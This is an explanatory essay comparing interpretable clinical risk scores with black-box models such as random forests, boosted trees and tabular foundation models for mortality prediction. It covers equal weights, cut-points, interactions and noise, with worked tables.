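*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more datasets but included no black-box models, so its results compare readable methods with one another and don't directly measure the accuracy gap. The figure of sixteen methods adds the nine that predicted numbers to the seven that predicted yes-or-no outcomes. Some did both, so there were twelve different methods.

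Of the 216 datasets, 79 had a yes-or-no outcome, the kind that matters for predicting death or readmission. The researchers trained each method on half of a dataset, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this four times. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and is high only when both are high. To keep the models readable, they limited decision trees to six levels.

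The explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the others on yes-or-no outcomes. Naive Bayes, which treats every variable as separate evidence, did poorly. The results for logistic regression, decision trees and the rest overlapped too much to rank them clearly. They still overlapped when the researchers changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two, as might happen when a hospital uses a model developed elsewhere.

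Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would perform best from features of the dataset, such as its size, its number of variables and how common the outcome was. This worked when the outcome was a number but failed when it was yes or no. One of the few patterns was that logistic regression ranked higher, and ordinary trees lower, when a single variable separated the two outcomes well. A hospital therefore has little choice but to try several readable methods on its own data.

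A program that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, with nearly the same accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long. The extra computing time matters little for a score that a hospital rebuilds once a year.

The datasets come from many fields besides medicine. The researchers also dropped columns with more than 30% of values missing, and then any rows that were still incomplete, which left the data more complete than hospital records usually are.

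### A random forest with more than 500 variables

The gap is sometimes large. Taylor, Pare and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of In-hospital Mortality in Emergency Department Patients With Sepsis*, trained a random forest on more than 500 variables from the electronic records of four hospitals. They built it with data from 4,222 emergency visits (210 deaths) and tested it on another 1,056 (50 deaths).

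| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| CURB-65 | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| mREMS | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| MEDS | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Single decision tree | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.77 |

CURB-65, mREMS and MEDS are bedside point scores. The random forest was more accurate than all five methods it was compared with, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain, even though the test set included only 50 deaths.

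The forest's lead of 0.13 over CURB-65 has at least three possible sources. The forest had about a hundred times as many variables, since CURB-65 uses only five. It also learned from patients at the same four hospitals, whereas CURB-65's points were set years earlier, and for pneumonia rather than sepsis in general. Local training alone can make a difference, as it did for GroupFasterRisk, whose lead over SAPS II was much smaller outside Boston. The forest's ability to combine variables accounts only for the part of the lead that these two advantages don't explain.

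The forest's lead of 0.10 over logistic regression also can't be attributed to the method alone. With only 210 deaths, a regression on all 500 variables would have overfitted badly without a penalty. A regression on a short list of variables would have lacked most of the information the forest used. A penalised regression on all the variables and a random forest on the five in CURB-65 would have helped to show how much of the lead came from the method.

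*Predicting mortality among septic patients presenting to the emergency department*, a smaller Swedish study of 445 patients at one hospital, suggests that a random forest may not need hundreds of variables. Its forest started with 91, but a version with only six, including fever, chills and low oxygen saturation, had an AUROC of 0.83 for death within seven days. If all six are yes-or-no items, they have only 64 possible combinations, so the model's predictions would fit in a printed table. However, the researchers tried every combination of variables on a small dataset, so the 0.83 is probably too high.

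Haas, Maier and Rothgang (2021), in *Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality*, show how much the inputs can affect accuracy when the method stays the same. Their simple model stores an odds ratio for each fact about a patient, such as being widowed, which compares the odds of death with and without that fact. It scores a patient by averaging the odds ratios of all the facts that apply. On 524,520 hospital cases, a version with 13 facts on topics such as sex, language and insurance had an AUROC of 0.69. A version that added diagnoses, drugs and procedures had 1,217 rules and an AUROC of 0.98.

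Hospitals should not expect an early warning to be this accurate, because diagnoses and procedures accumulate during a stay, and some of them, such as a severe haemorrhage or mechanical ventilation, describe a patient who is already close to death. The cases also included healthy newborns, who are easy to rank as low-risk. But Haas and colleagues gained 0.29 without using more complex arithmetic, far more than the forest gained over any other model in the emergency-department study.

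That random forest probably beat the bedside scores mostly because it used more variables and was trained on local data. Its lead over regression may come more from the method, because a forest can use hundreds of variables without overfitting as badly as an ordinary regression.

### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a newer kind of black box, a large neural network that its developers train on many tables before any hospital uses it. In *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) classify 45 such models and report that one, TabPFN-3, can handle tables with up to a million rows.

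TabPFN is a series of neural networks trained on artificial tables. To use one, a hospital supplies the records of past patients, including their outcomes, and the record of a new patient. The network takes all of these records as input and predicts the new patient's outcome without adjusting its weights to fit the hospital's data.

Tabular foundation models do well on general collections of datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report, lists clinical uses such as detecting pancreatic cancer early and telling complex spinal infections apart. Results on hospital data are more mixed, as these AUROCs from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) show.

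| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes and heart disease by less than the variation between test runs, while XGBoost leads on the two intensive-care datasets by much more than that variation.

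Sample size and the number of variables probably explain this pattern. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tested many methods on 12 smaller clinical datasets and on large intensive-care databases. Tabular foundation models were strongest with about 1,000 training patients. Beyond about 10,000, neural networks trained for the specific task matched or overtook several of them, and boosted trees rose in the rankings on the large databases.

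Some of these models handle a large database by retrieving past patients who resemble the new one and using only their records. If a record has 500 variables and only 20 matter for the outcome, the retrieved patients may resemble the new one mainly in the other 480. To address this, the researchers trained a separate program to measure similarity by the variables that matter. With this program, one foundation model had the best average rank on the intensive-care databases, although the model's developers ran the test themselves.

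The comparison with readable models remains unsettled. The benchmark included logistic regression, which ranked above several of the neural networks on the large databases, but it did not include a point score or an explainable boosting machine. Foundation models might help most where hospitals have only a few hundred patients, because a point score learned from so few patients can also overfit.

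They are also harder to audit than a random forest because an auditor would need access to both the network and the past patients' data it uses to make predictions. Replacing some of those patients can change a new patient's predicted risk even if the network stays the same.

### Why equal weights lose so little

Flag counts give every danger sign the same weight, even when some are worse than others. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that this often reduces accuracy only slightly, and that equal weights can even beat fitted ones on new cases. When Dawes predicted faculty ratings of graduate students, an equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression weights tested on students not used to fit them. Regression did better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with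 0.34 for equal weights, but data from 861 patients were available to fit the regression.

An invented example shows why. Suppose breathing rate, blood pressure and urea all predict death, and each is scaled so that 1 means one standard deviation worse than average. The best possible weights are 3, 2 and 1, which give an AUROC of 0.80. A hospital doesn't know those weights, so it has to use equal ones or estimate them from its own patients. With few patients, it might estimate 3, 3 and −1, which wrongly treats worse urea as lowering the risk of death.

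| Weights | AUROC if the measurements are unrelated | AUROC if each pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible: 3, 2, 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Fitted to few patients: 3, 3, −1 | 0.765 | 0.785 |

(The calculation assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution among both the patients who die and those who survive.)

Equal weights lose 0.018 when the measurements are unrelated, but only 0.005 when they are correlated. If measurements are correlated, a patient with one bad value tends to have others, so shifting weight between measurements hardly changes who scores highest. The poorly fitted weights do worse than equal weights in both columns.

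Equal weights still put some patients in the wrong order. For example, one patient's breathing might be 2 standard deviations worse than average, with all other values average. Another might have average breathing, but blood pressure 1 standard deviation worse than average and urea 2 standard deviations worse. The best weights give these patients scores of 6 and 4, but equal weights give them 2 and 3. Such pairs are less common when the measurements are correlated.

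Genetic data, with thousands of variables and few patients, are an extreme case. In 2008 Donoho and Jin studied classification when only a few features are useful and each is weak. One of their methods keeps the features that pass a threshold and gives each a weight of +1 or −1, however far past the threshold it lies. Zhao and colleagues (2014) examined a similar method called más-o-menos ("more or less"). It adds or subtracts every standardised variable, depending on the direction of its link with the outcome. It ranked patients no worse than penalised regressions, and sometimes better, on 27 cancer studies with 3,833 patients in total.

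These results help explain how, with only 512 patients, UFA's count of 138 flags came so close to a random forest, but they don't justify equal weights everywhere. In the Singapore data, after adjusting for other variables, metastatic cancer multiplied a patient's rate of death by 6.7, while a previous stroke multiplied it by 1.4. A regression adds its weights on a logarithmic scale, where cancer counts more than five times as much as a previous stroke. A score that gave each condition one point would badly underestimate the danger of cancer, and Wang and colleagues had enough data, with 87,412 admissions, to avoid that error.

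### Noisy outcomes and nearly tied models

Chance also narrows the gap. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes because one develops a blood clot that nothing in the record pointed to. No model can predict such events, so they lower the scores of both good and mediocre models.

Suppose one model correctly classifies 95% of patients as in danger or safe, and a simpler one classifies 90% correctly. If unforeseeable events then reverse the expected outcome for 30% of patients, the better model's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 68%, and the simpler model's is 66%. These events reduce the gap from five points to two, or ten patients in a test set of 500.

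Semenova, Rudin and Parr study the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best one. They argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model, so it is worth looking for one. In 2023, they and Chen added that noise tends to enlarge the set. Noisy data make complex models unstable from sample to sample, so researchers who use cross-validation tend to choose simpler models, many of which perform almost equally well.

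The argument explains why programs such as GroupFasterRisk can find several good scorecards for the same patients. It doesn't guarantee that a good scorecard exists for a particular disease, because a large set of good models might still contain none simple enough to fit on a card. Scorecards and black-box models can also be equally accurate because the recorded variables carry little information about the outcome. In that case, every model will predict equally badly, and a hospital would gain more from a new blood test than from a new algorithm.

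### What a single cut-point throws away

A threshold-based classifier loses information every time it turns a measurement into a yes or no. Suppose the risk of death on a ward is about 12% at a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg and rises steadily as the pressure falls. A model with a single flag for pressures below 100 gives the same predicted risk to every patient on the same side of 100.

| Systolic pressure | True risk | Risk from a single flag |
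|---|---|---|
| 101 mmHg | 11.6% | 6% |
| 99 mmHg | 12.2% | 17% |
| 70 mmHg | 25.0% | 17% |

The men at 101 and 99 are almost equally ill, and a second reading a minute later might reverse their order, but the model assigns the man at 99 nearly three times the risk of the man at 101. It also assigns him the same risk as the man at 70, who is in much greater danger.

In their 2006 article *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression: a bad idea*, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei argued against splitting continuous predictors into two groups. If a variable is normally distributed and has a linear effect on the outcome, splitting it at the median keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information. Splitting blood pressure this way in 900 patients gives about as much information as the exact readings of 573.

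Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) used British general-practice records to compare models for predicting heart disease and hip fractures. On separate data, models that cut continuous variables into groups ranked patients by risk less well and were less useful for decisions than models that fitted the variables' effects as straight lines or curves.

Using more cut-points recovers much of the lost accuracy. Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed both in patients who die and in those who survive, and averages one standard deviation higher in those who die. Cut-points spaced evenly from a little below the lower average to a little above the higher one give these AUROCs.

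| Cut-points | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| Uncut marker | 0.76 |

Splitting a variable at a single cut-point lowers accuracy by 0.07, but using four cut-points lowers it by only about 0.01. The 4C score divides age with four cut-points, which is one reason its accuracy can stay close to XGBoost's. Using the doctors' ranges lowered the accuracy of Caruana's additive model for pneumonia by a similarly small amount.

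Flag counts can recover some of the lost detail in another way. If a program makes separate flags for a patient's lowest, average and latest blood pressure, a patient with a pressure of 70 probably triggers all three, and a patient with a pressure of 99 perhaps one. The overlapping flags work roughly like several cut-points on the same measurement.

### Interactions between variables

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. Trees can represent this, but a flag count or point score normally can't because it adds its parts. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney failure, and a hospital has equal numbers of patients in each of the four groups below. The last column shows the risks predicted by a logistic regression with one weight for the drug and one for kidney failure.

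| Kidney failure | Drug | True risk | Risk from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | 2% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 27% |

The regression gets every risk wrong, but its AUROC is 0.73, the same as that of a model that predicts the true risks. It still ranks the patients in real danger highest, and it makes needless distinctions only among patients whose true risk is 5%. An interaction like this one harms calibration more than ranking, so anyone who looks only at AUROC can miss it.

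A score that adds a separate weight for each variable loses AUROC when an interaction reverses a variable's effect. For example, drugs that dissolve clots help many patients whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but endanger those whose stroke comes from a bleed. Suppose the risk were 5% with the right treatment and 20% with the wrong one, and all four combinations of treatment and stroke type were equally common. A score with one weight for treatment and one for stroke type would do no better than guessing, while a tree using the same two variables would have an AUROC of 0.67. A readable model can also represent the interaction, with an if-then rule or one of the pairwise terms in Caruana's additive model, if a person or program finds the right pair. Complete reversals are probably rare among ordinary danger signs, since low blood pressure and low oxygen are bad signs in almost everyone.

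Some hospital comparisons suggest that combinations of variables matter. *Mortality Risk for Acute Cholangitis (MAC)* compared eleven kinds of model for predicting death from an infection of the bile ducts. Researchers used established cut-points to turn 13 variables into 22 predictors, which they gave to every model. A random forest had a mean AUROC of 0.915, and logistic regression did much worse. Cut-points can't explain the difference, since both models had the same predictors, and the researchers suspect complex relations among the variables. However, picking the best of eleven models somewhat overstates its accuracy.

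*The statistical importance of P-POSSUM scores for predicting mortality after emergency laparotomy* compared a random forest with logistic regression on the same variables in older patients who had emergency abdominal surgery. The forest had a higher AUROC (0.93 versus 0.88) but identified only 43% of the deaths, compared with 61% for the regression. A lower alert threshold would probably have fixed this, but a hospital that used the forest without changing the threshold would have missed more dying patients than with the regression.

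### Trends, free text and large samples

Black-box models are also more accurate when they can use information that a simple score leaves out, as eCART does with trends over the past day. People have to choose which trends to add to a point score, while a boosted model can select from hundreds during training. Images are even harder to reduce to a few flags. Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that machine learning outperformed the Cox model on imaging data and on clinical data with very many variables, but gained little on ordinary tabular data.

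Doctors' notes contain details that forms don't record, such as how a child was behaving after a fall. Until recently, a readable model could use these details only if staff first turned them into yes-or-no answers. HACHI uses a language model to do this instead.

Large samples let a flexible model learn weak patterns that couldn't be told apart from chance in a few hundred patients. They also make simple models more accurate, so the accuracy gap doesn't necessarily grow. Belfer, summarising research for the website JournalFeed, describes a study of more than 2.3 million emergency department visits by children. The researchers built a logistic regression and a boosted tree model that used data from the first four hours, such as vital signs and age, to predict which children would develop sepsis within 48 hours. Both models performed very well.
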